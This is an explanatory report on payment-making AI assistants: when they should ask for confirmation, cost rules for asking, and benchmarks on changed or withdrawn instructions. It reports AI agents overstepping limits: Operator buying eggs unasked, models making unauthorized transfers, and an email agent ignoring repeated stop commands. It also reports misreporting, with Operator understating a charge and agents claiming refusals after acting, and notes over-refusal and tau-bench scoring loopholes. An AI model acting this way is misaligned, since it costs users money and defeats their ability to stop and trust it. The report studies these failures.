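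Evidence from the EU is more limited. In a February 2026 survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those, or about a third of the population, said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These figures are self-reported. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* cites a French clearing house's figures for the first month, when 80% of 180 million checks returned a match or partial match. The remaining fifth presumably includes failed checks as well as wrong names, so an assistant that treated every result short of a match as a mistake would interrupt many legitimate payments.

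The name check is weaker against fraud, because a scammer can persuade the victim to ignore it. The Payment Systems Regulator describes scammers who explained a mismatch by saying the bank had just opened a "safe" account for the victim. Others supplied an account whose name matched. In France, fraud by manipulating the payer rose 34% in 2025 to €516 million, mostly through transfers, according to Banque de France's *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). The check was in force for less than three months of that year, so the increase is weak evidence about whether it works.

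An assistant could accidentally defeat the payee name check. After a close match, the user can correct the name and try again. If the assistant makes that correction without telling the user, the second check returns a match and the user never learns that the names differed. The assistant should therefore compare the name on the account with the name the user gave and show the user any difference.

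### Two people called Sam Rivera

When the user says on Monday, "Pay Sam Rivera £900 rent on Friday", the assistant has to choose between the landlord and the friend. A name check can't distinguish them, because both accounts belong to someone called Sam Rivera. Pay.UK also notes that payments to existing payees may not be checked.

The word "rent" is a better clue. If the landlord has received £900 marked "rent" every month, the user almost certainly means the landlord, although the user may now be renting the friend's spare room. Because the assistant can still undo a scheduled payment, it could schedule the rent to the landlord and immediately tell the user that it chose the Sam Rivera who received last month's rent over the other saved payee. That would meet the third condition without delaying the payment.

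On Wednesday the user says "make it next Monday". An assistant that remembers Monday's conversation would probably know that "it" means the rent. One that has lost the conversation has to search the pending payments, where it finds two to Sam Rivera, one for £900 and one for £45. It should ask which one to move and give the amounts and dates, because the payee's name doesn't distinguish them.

Suppose the assistant moves the £45 payment instead, and waits until Friday morning to tell the user that another payment also fitted. Under the 6.20pm cut-off used earlier, the user can still change the £45 payment until Friday evening, but the deadline for delaying the rent passed on Thursday evening, so the £900 leaves on Friday. The assistant needs to disclose the doubt before the earliest cut-off among all the payments the user might have meant, even if it can undo its own change after that.

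## Deciding when to ask the user

Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, an assistant may have to ask the user even when a mistake is very unlikely. That is reasonable for a £900 transfer, but for a £4 coffee every morning, the questions would soon bother the user more than an occasional mistake would. A general rule for when to ask therefore has to weigh the likelihood and size of a mistake against the trouble of asking.

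### A cost rule for asking

In 1999 the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described how software can make this trade-off. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and chose the option with the highest average. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the averages for acting and asking are:

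- Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)
- Asking: p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

Here A means acting, D means asking the user, G means that the user wants the action and ¬G means that the user does not. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the action, and much better when the user does not. So the program does nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is low, asks when it is in the middle and acts when it is high.

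For a payment, the utilities can be amounts of money. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that the payment is unwanted, L the loss that the user cannot recover and c the cost of asking. Let d be the chance that a user who is asked notices the problem. Horvitz has no separate term for noticing, but it fits into the utility of asking about an unwanted action:

| | The payment is wanted | The payment is unwanted |
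|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 0 | −L |
| Ask first | −c | −c − (1 − d) × L |

Paying without asking costs q × L on average. Asking first costs c + q × (1 − d) × L, because some users approve the unwanted payment anyway. Asking is cheaper when:

q × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents. Suppose that 1% of payments are unwanted, that users notice 60% of them when asked, and that a question costs 20p in time and annoyance. These numbers are only illustrative, and L is the full amount of the payment:

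- For £900, the question prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × £900 = £5.40 on average, so the assistant should ask.
- For £4, it prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × £4 = 2.4p, so the assistant should not.

The break-even amount is about £33. It rises quickly if users pay less attention:

| Chance of noticing (d) | Average loss prevented on £900 | Smallest payment worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | £5.40 | £33 |
| 0.3 | £2.70 | £67 |
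| 0.1 | 90p | £200 |
| 0.02 | 18p | £1,000 |

In the last row, asking about the rent is no longer worth 20p. The payment is as risky as before, with an average loss of £9, but asking no longer reduces that risk. The user then needs another protection, such as a delay before the money leaves or a confirmation that is easier to check.

Asking too often can lower d, the user's chance of noticing an error, because users become habituated to the questions. A hundred questions about £4 payments cost £20 and prevent £2.40 of losses. If they also cut d from 0.6 to 0.3, every later question about a £900 payment prevents £2.70 less in losses.

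The loss L can be very different from the amount of the payment. If the rent goes to the right landlord on the wrong day, L may be an overdraft fee. If the user can still cancel a scheduled payment, L should be reduced to account for the chance that the user notices the mistake in time. The probability q also changes with the evidence. On Sunday evening, "actually, leave it" might make it equally likely that the user does or doesn't want the payment. With q at 50%, asking would prevent an average loss of £270 if the bank still allowed cancellation.

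The burden c of a question depends on when it arrives. Horvitz found that people wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help with longer emails, so the program did. An assistant scheduling Friday's rent on Monday can also wait for a convenient moment to ask, as long as the user has time to answer before the cut-off.

An unanswered question is a bigger problem for payments than it was for LookOut, which withdrew its offer. If the user doesn't answer and the assistant has not yet ordered the payment, Sam does not get the rent, but if the bank already has the order, the money leaves the account anyway.

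### Placing checks in a longer task

The cost rule considers one payment at a time, but an assistant booking a holiday may take dozens of steps before it pays for anything, and a wrong date near the start spoils most of the later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing where in such a task the assistant should stop and ask.

They first watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as travel planning and image editing. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

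1. Confirm: the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from there.

The model estimates how long this will take. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

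T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- C(j) is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j.
- P(no error) is the chance that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right, which is the product of the steps' individual success rates.
- P(first error at m) is the chance that the agent gets the steps before m right and step m wrong.
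- D(m) is the time needed to inspect each step from i + 1 to m, F(m) the time to explain the correction and R(m) the time to redo steps m to j.
- V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified everything up to step k.

Each extra check takes time to confirm, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error. The software always puts a check at the final step, then works backwards to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. It schedules fewer checks when the agent is more reliable.

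Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who used a simulated agent for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them.

The extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every task in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of such tasks would have had none, and the extra checks would probably have wasted time on those. So the average saving would be smaller in practice, especially with a more reliable agent.

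A bigger limitation for payments is that the model accounts only for time. If the agent sends £900 to the wrong account, the model treats the mistake as a step to redo, which might take ten seconds. But redoing it sends a second £900 to the right account without recovering the first. The fastest schedule could even put the check after the payment. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limitation, and suggest accounting for money and risk too and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

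The two approaches work fairly well together. For the holiday, an early check on the dates and hotel would save time, and the cost rule would add another check just before the assistant charges the card. The model also assumes that users who check always notice an error. In five of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, people missed one, although in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's hotel choice was wrong.

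### Which rule should the assistant follow?

Few products will calculate q × d × L for every payment. They can use simpler rules, which give different answers for the same payments. The mandate in this table covers coffee up to £5 and £900 a month to the landlord:

| Rule | £4 at the usual café | £900 to the landlord | £900 to a new payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask before paying | Ask | Ask | Ask |
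| Ask above £33 | Pay | Ask | Ask |
| Ask when something is unusual | Pay | Pay | Ask |
| Act within a mandate | Pay | Pay | Ask |

OpenAI designed Operator, an early agent that used websites on the user's behalf, to always ask before completing a purchase. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. Sending an email and deleting a calendar event also required confirmation. According to OpenAI, Operator was supposed to hand control to the user when a site needed payment details. Always asking is a simple rule, but it leads to many unnecessary questions about small purchases.

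A spending limit is the cost rule with q, d and c fixed in advance. It removes most unnecessary questions, but an assistant could still make ten unwanted £30 payments without asking. To prevent this, the limit could also apply to the day's total, as Ryt Bank's threshold for a second authentication factor does.

An assistant that asks about unusual payments is trying to estimate q, the chance that a payment is unwanted, for each one. With the earlier figures, it should ask about a £4 payment only if q exceeds about 8%, while for £900 the threshold is 0.037%, or one in 2,700. Such a small probability would be very hard to estimate reliably. An unwanted payment can also look completely normal. If the user has moved out and forgotten to tell the assistant, the £900 to Sam looks the same as last month's.

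With a mandate, the user makes one larger decision in advance instead of approving each payment. This makes sense for frequent small payments, because asking about a £4 coffee 250 times a year would cost £50 and prevent £6 of losses. The mandate's limits also cap what the assistant can lose, but they don't make it more likely that the user wants the payments within them.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that a policy tied to specific tools should determine which actions fall under the rule, because a model might misjudge the stakes from the wording of the request. For example, "Send Sam the usual" sounds casual even if the usual amount is £900. Under such a policy, the software would stop every call to the transfer tool until the user approved that exact step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, their checks blocked 87.5–91%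 of hazardous actions and let 75–92% of authorized scenarios go ahead. The second range matters too, because customers would soon complain if a bank's assistant wrongly held up a quarter of their payments.

In the customer-service test tau-bench, an agent must list the details of any change to an order or a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the user before making it. A customer who says "I'd like to return the lamp" has made a request, but has not yet agreed to a particular refund to a particular card. Under this rule, the assistant handling the rent would have to state the payee, amount and date after Monday's message and wait for a yes, then do so again on Wednesday before moving the payment.

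An agent can score well on tau-bench without following this rule. The test mainly compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, so an agent can pass by making the right change without permission. On some tasks the correct outcome is to change nothing, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a result in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, beating GPT-4o.

### An assistant that bought eggs without asking

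In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged in to grocery delivery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator first found eggs for $5.99, but the shop had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from the computer.

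A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator had chosen eggs for $13.19 and paid for priority delivery, plus a tip and other fees. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and that its safeguards had fallen short. The company was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter confirmation requirements. It also said it would better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

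Fowler had authorized a search, and no reasonable reading of his request allowed Operator to make the purchase. Asking him to confirm would very likely have prevented it, because he would have seen a checkout he had never asked for. But whether Operator asked him depended on the same model that had misunderstood the task. If the card itself had required Fowler's approval for each purchase, Operator could not have skipped the approval.

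### How often models ask when they should

The main measure of this behaviour is confirmation recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the assistant asked first. At launch, OpenAI's Operator had an average recall of 92% on 607 tasks across 20 categories. OpenAI reports that a later version reached 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports 91% overall for Operator's successor and again 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because its test marked many correct confirmations as failures.

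OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give newer results, which presumably also measure recall:

| Model | Financial transactions | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 93% |

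So models have been good at asking before financial transactions since 2025, and their general scores have barely changed. The 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean one missed confirmation in 50, although the drop from 100% may be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, released in September, was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or take other harmful actions in realistic tests.

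A score of 100% also does not rule out occasional failures. OpenAI does not give the number of financial tests. If the 607 Operator tasks were spread evenly across categories, each category had about 30. An assistant that failed to ask the user 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30.

Recall does not count unnecessary questions, so an assistant that asked before every click would score 100%. This could matter more as models become more cautious. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

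The test also does not measure whether the question helps. If the user has two payees named Sam Rivera and the assistant asks "Pay Sam Rivera £900?", the test can count a success even though the user cannot tell which one will get the money. If r is recall and d is the chance that the user catches an unwanted payment when asked about it, the assistant and user together catch a share r × d of unwanted payments. With d at 0.6, raising recall from 98% to 100% increases this share from 58.8% to 60%. Raising d to 0.8 with recall at 98% increases it to 78.4%. For the newest models, asking better questions would therefore probably prevent more unwanted payments than asking slightly more reliably.

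OpenAI's early estimate of how much its safeguards help looks optimistic. Without them, Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 typical requests, five of them irreversible or possibly severe. OpenAI said these safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk by about 90%. If Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown to achieve that reduction, unless other safeguards made up the difference.

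The scores for financial transactions also provide little evidence about how an assistant would handle rent payments. OpenAI's 2025 agents could make purchases but were supposed to refuse bank transfers. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers in 89% of tests, down from 98% for the later version of Operator. A bank's assistant has to make transfers, so its developer would need to test directly whether it asks for confirmation before making them. The newer models do let developers supply their own confirmation policy, in addition to OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions.

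### When the instruction itself looks wrong

Sometimes the assistant should stop because the request makes no sense or would do too much damage. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, one change to the instruction, the tools or the records means that the agent should refuse or ask. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

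Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs. It also came first in the category for high-stakes actions, with 53.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 6.7%. Each category had 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried each pair once, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested and may do better.

Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, one of them to a recipient named "IRS Tax Department", and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not have enough money. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that they lacked a tool needed to verify the payment. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

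In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should not have acted, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. A user told that the assistant had not sent the rent would have no reason to cancel the payment or ask for the money back.

Models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that involved only requests for information.

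These results are much worse than OpenAI's confirmation scores, but the tests measure different things. OpenAI gives the model a policy that identifies the actions needing confirmation, so the model has to recognise a purchase and follow the rule. In AgentAbstain, the model has to work out that something is wrong with a particular request. This difference is a reason to require approval for every large transfer, rather than only when the model detects a problem. Under a fixed rule, the $5,000,000 transfer would have needed the user's approval even though the models detected nothing wrong with it.

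### Should a standing permission replace asking each time?

The case for standing permission is that an assistant is meant to act on the user's behalf. When OpenAI launched Operator, Futurism complained that having to approve important actions undercut that purpose. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants would rather do a task personally than check every step the agent takes. People already let banks pay their rent by standing order without approving it every month. An assistant that asked each time would be less convenient than the standing order it replaced, and the rent would be late whenever the user missed the question.

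Standing permission also saves the user's attention for payments that need it. If the payee and amount are fixed, a monthly confirmation can catch little, and after a year of identical requests the user may approve a different request without reading it.

The main argument against it is that people change their minds. A permission records what the user wanted when they gave it, so it doesn't prevent a payment they no longer want. Asking each time gives them a chance to say no. A broad permission also leaves more to the assistant's judgment. "Buy groceries when we run low, up to £100 a week" would have allowed a purchase much like Fowler's eggs.

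Supporters could reply that users can give the assistant more freedom over time as it proves reliable. A reviewer quoted by Futurism argued that companies need to convince people they can trust agents to act on their own. Another participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee, whose work needs less checking after several tasks without errors. The study's model can account for this by updating its estimate of the agent's reliability after each success or failure.

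For large payments, however, one user's experience can never provide enough evidence. If the estimate starts with no information either way, the standard version of this method puts the chance of a mistake on the next payment at 1/(n + 2) after n payments without one. With the earlier figures, the assistant could stop asking about £4 payments after ten successes. For £900 payments it would need 2,698 successes, which would take about 225 years if the payments were monthly rent. A bank could pool many customers' records, but it would have to find out which payments they had not wanted, including those nobody reported.

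The better choice probably depends on how much the permission leaves open. For coffee or a bus fare, a weekly limit is enough. For the rent, a permission that fixes the landlord's account, the amount and the day leaves the assistant little to get wrong. The assistant could then send a reminder while the user can still cancel. A reminder takes the user less effort than a question because they need to respond only if something has changed. A new payee, a higher amount or a different date should still require the user's approval.

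In the running example, even a well-timed reminder might not be enough. A user who wrote "make it next Monday" on Wednesday might ignore Thursday's reminder, believing the assistant had already moved the payment.

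## Detecting a changed or withdrawn instruction

After every change, the assistant has to work out the current instruction, meaning what the user wants now. An earlier request that the user has replaced or withdrawn is a stale instruction if it still influences what the assistant does. For example, whether a rent payment moves to Monday depends on how the assistant understood the message the user sent on Wednesday.

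### Three kinds of edit

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a request as a set of separate goals, G. The user can change the set in three ways:

- Add: G becomes G ∪ {g}, so the new goal g joins the others.
- Replace: G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}, so g′ takes the place of g.
- Withdraw: G becomes G \ {g}, so g leaves the set.

The rent messages then look like this:

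| Message | Edit | What the user wants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay Sam Rivera £900 rent on Friday" | Add the payee, amount and date | £900 to the landlord on Friday |
| "make it next Monday" | Replace the date | £900 to the landlord next Monday |
| "actually, leave it" | Withdraw everything, or change nothing | No payment, or the same as before |

Choosing the wrong type of edit can be expensive. If the assistant treats "make it next Monday" as an additional payment, Sam gets £900 on Friday and another £900 on Monday. The order of edits matters too, since "make it £950" followed by "no, £900 was right" should leave the amount at £900.

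*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) divides changes differently. A user can reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to another task while keeping some of the details. "Make it a standing order instead" would be a switch, because the payee and amount stay the same but the assistant needs a different tool. The paper has no separate type for withdrawals, which may be the most important kind of change for payments.

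Users can withdraw one detail, such as the payment reference, or the whole payment. If they withdraw the whole payment, the set of goals is empty, but the bank may still hold an order, which the assistant also has to cancel.

### Changes that are hard to recognise

The meaning of "actually, leave it" depends on what "it" is. If the user has just asked whether the rent could go on Tuesday instead, "it" is probably the proposed move, and the payment should stay on Monday. If nobody has proposed a change, "it" is more likely to be the payment itself. The assistant therefore needs to remember changes the user considered as well as those they made. In the rent example, the previous message is four days old and no proposal is open, which suggests the user wants to cancel, but they may have been thinking about another date without mentioning it. Because "Shall I leave it?" would be just as ambiguous,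 the assistant should ask, "Should I cancel Monday's £900 to Sam, or still send it?"

People also correct themselves mid-sentence. In "Send Sam £45 on the 12th, sorry, 15", the last number could be a new date or a new amount. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that when a user replaced a value, models often put the new one in the wrong field of a function call. A voice assistant that starts work before the user has finished speaking could miss the correction.

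A conditional change takes longer to resolve. Suppose the user writes on Wednesday, "cancel it if he hasn't replied by Sunday." The assistant needs to know which message Sam should reply to, be able to see the reply, and still be able to cancel on Sunday. Under the 6.20pm cut-off used earlier, the user can stop Monday's payment only until Friday evening, two days before the condition is settled. The assistant should point this out on Wednesday and suggest an earlier deadline.

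An assistant can also misjudge whether a condition has been met. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer who wanted to cancel a flight only if it was refundable. A DeepSeek agent wrongly decided that the booking was still within the 24-hour refund window. The customer approved the cancellation, believing a full refund was available, and the agent cancelled a booking that did not qualify. Asking for approval did not help because the customer was relying on the agent's mistake.

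Waiting for a condition is harder when the user's wishes change. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 216 cases of buying a car, finding a house or booking tickets. The assistant had to watch for a suitable option, tell the user when one appeared and otherwise stay silent. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, completed 98% of the simple cases but 72% of those in which the user's wishes changed and it had to update what it was watching for.

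Some messages are not instructions. "I might move out in March" does not cancel Monday's rent, and "I need to pay Sam on Monday" may be a remark about a payment the assistant has already scheduled. If the assistant treats the second as a new request, it could pay Sam twice. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a checklist that marks steps as to do, done or cancelled, and a brief stating that mentioning a finished step is not an order to repeat it. With such a checklist, the assistant could see that Monday's payment is already scheduled.

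The change may also never appear in the conversation. The user or the other holder of a joint account could cancel the rent payment in the banking app on Thursday. The assistant's notes would still show the payment as scheduled, and if the assistant treated the missing order as a fault, it might set the payment up again. It should check the bank's records before acting and ask about any difference. It should also keep track of who requested each change. Depending on the account's terms, a partner who writes "don't pay Sam, I gave him cash" may have as much right to stop the payment as the user had to order it. A request from Sam for £950 changes nothing until an account holder agrees.

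### How often old requests still affect the answer

Zhang, Cao and colleagues measured the problem with IntentFlux, a benchmark published in September 2026. They started with tasks with an automatic or other established grading method, such as writing code, solving maths problems, querying databases and calling functions. They split each task into goals and had an AI model play a user who reveals and changes those goals during a conversation.

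The stale information in the conversations is either a value that the user later replaces, such as the wrong programming language, or a requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the final request.

The researchers compared each conversation with a single message containing the same final request. The easy, medium and hard conversations allowed up to one, three and five replaced values per goal, and up to the same number of withdrawn requirements in total. The table gives the share of 125 tasks that each model got fully right:

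| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
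| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Every model did much worse in the conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score in the hard condition, although it did about as well as the others with a single message. Few people would change one payment as often as the users in the hard conversations do, so the easy condition is probably closer to the rent example. Even there, the share of fully correct answers fell by 0.19 to 0.30.

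Longer conversations might be harder for models even if nothing changes. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with the same number of turns, in which the user stated the whole request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in these unchanged conversations and 0.469 in the ones with changes. Length alone therefore explains only a small part of the drop in score. But because the unchanged conversations also gave the full request at once, the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing a request from that of revealing it piece by piece.

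Function calling, the task most like ordering a payment, was an exception to the general pattern. In a larger test of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks, its score on one set of coding tasks fell from 0.582 in the easy condition to 0.273 in the hard one, while its function-calling score rose from 0.657 to 0.705. Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not establish why. But Qwen3.5-122B got 20 of 21 function-calling tasks right from a single message and only 14 of 21 from a changing conversation.

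None of the tasks are bank payments. A bank's assistant may do better than these results, because a payment has only a few fields and the assistant can look up the existing order. But a 30% failure rate on function calls would still be far too high for rent payments.

### Keeping a list of what the user still wants

An obvious remedy is to write down the current instruction after every message. Zhang, Cao and colleagues built StateForge to do this. A second language model, the tracker, reads each message and updates a list of active requirements. It removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that followed from it. The system then puts the list just before the user's latest message, where the main model can easily use it. Another step checks the format of the answer.

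When a user changes a payment instruction, the assistant also needs to discard any conclusions it based on the old one. For example, on Monday an assistant might plan to send a reminder on Thursday, before the bank's cut-off for Friday's rent payment. If the user then moves the payment to the following Monday, the reminder should move to Friday.

StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score on the medium conversations from 0.367 to 0.467, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.171 for the gain. When the researchers supplied a list of requirements known to be correct, the score rose to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message. The model therefore made mistakes even with the correct requirements. The old conversation was also still in the input and may have continued to influence it.

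It is less clear that the list itself caused StateForge's gain. In a second set of runs, StateForge scored 0.428, while two simpler systems that wrote an ordinary recap with the same number of model calls scored 0.403 and 0.441. These differences could easily be due to chance. A plain recap may work about as well as the list, as long as something updates it before the model answers.

Summarizing the conversation to save space did not reliably help. The model alone scored 0.367, compared with 0.354 for Deep Agents, which keeps a rolling summary of the conversation, and 0.392 for OpenHarness, which shortens the history in two stages. Such summaries may keep the user's instructions without showing which are still valid. For example, "The user asked for Friday and later mentioned Monday" is accurate and short, but the model still has to work out which day to use.

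A simpler remedy may be for the user to restate the complete final request after changing it. On 100 simulated tasks such as ordering deliveries and arranging travel, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.697 when it received the final request directly and 0.594 when the request changed during the conversation. The score rose to 0.720 when the user restated the complete final request at the end. The model fully completed 19% of tasks in all three cases, so restating the request improved only partial credit.

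Users will rarely restate their whole request unprompted, but the assistant can do it for them. After Wednesday's message, it could reply, "£900 to Sam Rivera, your landlord, next Monday instead of this Friday." Unlike the simulated user's restatement, which was always correct, the assistant's might be wrong, but the user would then at least have something specific to correct.

### Changes that arrive while the assistant is working

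In IntentFlux's main test, the model answers only after the user has finished changing the request. A payment assistant may already have filled in a form or placed an order when the change arrives. Three other benchmarks test agents in the middle of a task, and each measures something different:

| Benchmark | How the request changes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AgentChangeBench, October 2025 | A customer moves on to another goal | How many turns the agent takes to notice, including in banking |
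| InterruptBench, April 2026 | The user adds, corrects or removes details | How an agent does if it never receives the change |
| IntentFlux, September 2026 | The user adds, replaces or withdraws goals | Whether stale information leads to a wrong answer |
| DynaRev, October 2026 | The user adds or replaces requirements, sometimes under a condition | Whether reacting at once leads to the right result |

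Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) wrote 315 customer-service tasks for *AgentChangeBench*, 50 of them in banking. In one, a customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. They counted an agent as recovered from a change of goal if it acknowledged the new goal and did not pass the customer to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. These models are now old, and the customers often announced the change outright. The new goal also usually came after the old one rather than cancelling it, so an agent could do well without discarding an outdated instruction.

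The researchers also found the opposite problem in some agents, which asked "Please confirm" three times in a row after they had finished a step. An assistant that tries too hard to catch every change of mind could do the same.

InterruptBench covers changes to the task itself. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on simulated websites and interrupted them, by default, 60% of the way through. For comparison, they also ran the models without the interruption and graded them against the final request. When the user corrected a mistake, agents that never received the correction almost always failed, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than half the time when it did receive it. When the user removed a detail, receiving the message made less difference, because agents often reached the right result without it. But an assistant that misses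 a message withdrawing a payment would send the money.

In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a place called Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent could acknowledge the message but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong route. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with the rent, telling the user "I've moved it to Monday" while the bank's order still has Friday's date. It should read the order back from the bank before saying that the date has changed.

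*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used real websites and newer models. In its 181 tasks, each change arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results, so that fast and slow agents get it at a comparable point. Some changes depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user who wants a daytime flight may accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

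The five models fully completed between 28.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 43.1% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 36.5%. Tasks had an average of about seven requirements, and an agent had to meet all of them to succeed. On average, the models met between 60% and 74% of the requirements.

Changes to the request may not be the main reason for these low rates. On 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, the researchers compared giving models the requirements gradually with giving them the full request at the start. Receiving the requirements gradually improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and made no difference to the rest. This doesn't necessarily contradict IntentFlux, because adding a requirement doesn't make an earlier one stale. Replacing or withdrawing requirements may cause most of the harm, though the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to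 be sure.

DynaRev also checks what the agent does immediately after a change. All five models reacted appropriately about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol eventually met 59% of the changed requirements when it had reacted well and 47% when it had not, and the gap was smaller for the other models. In one failure, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become eligible, then chose a more expensive one. So an immediate reply of "OK, I'll cancel it" is weak evidence that the assistant will cancel the payment.

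Rewriting the accumulated instructions as one up-to-date request helped here too, raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 0.647 to 0.718 on a subset of the tasks and reducing the average number of steps from 50 to 45. Starting again in a fresh browser lowered the score to 0.586 with the accumulated instructions and 0.525 with the rewritten request, partly because the agent had to repeat its work. For payments, starting again could also lead the assistant to create a second order without removing the first.

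None of the four benchmarks tests the simplest change, in which the user calls off the whole task. The user still wants something done at the end of every conversation, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant would recognise "actually, leave it" as a cancellation and stop.

### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using an agent that ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on a user's own computer and accounts. She asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting messages anyway.

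The screenshot Yue posted shows her using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6.00pm she asked what was going on. At 6.01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6.02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6.03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

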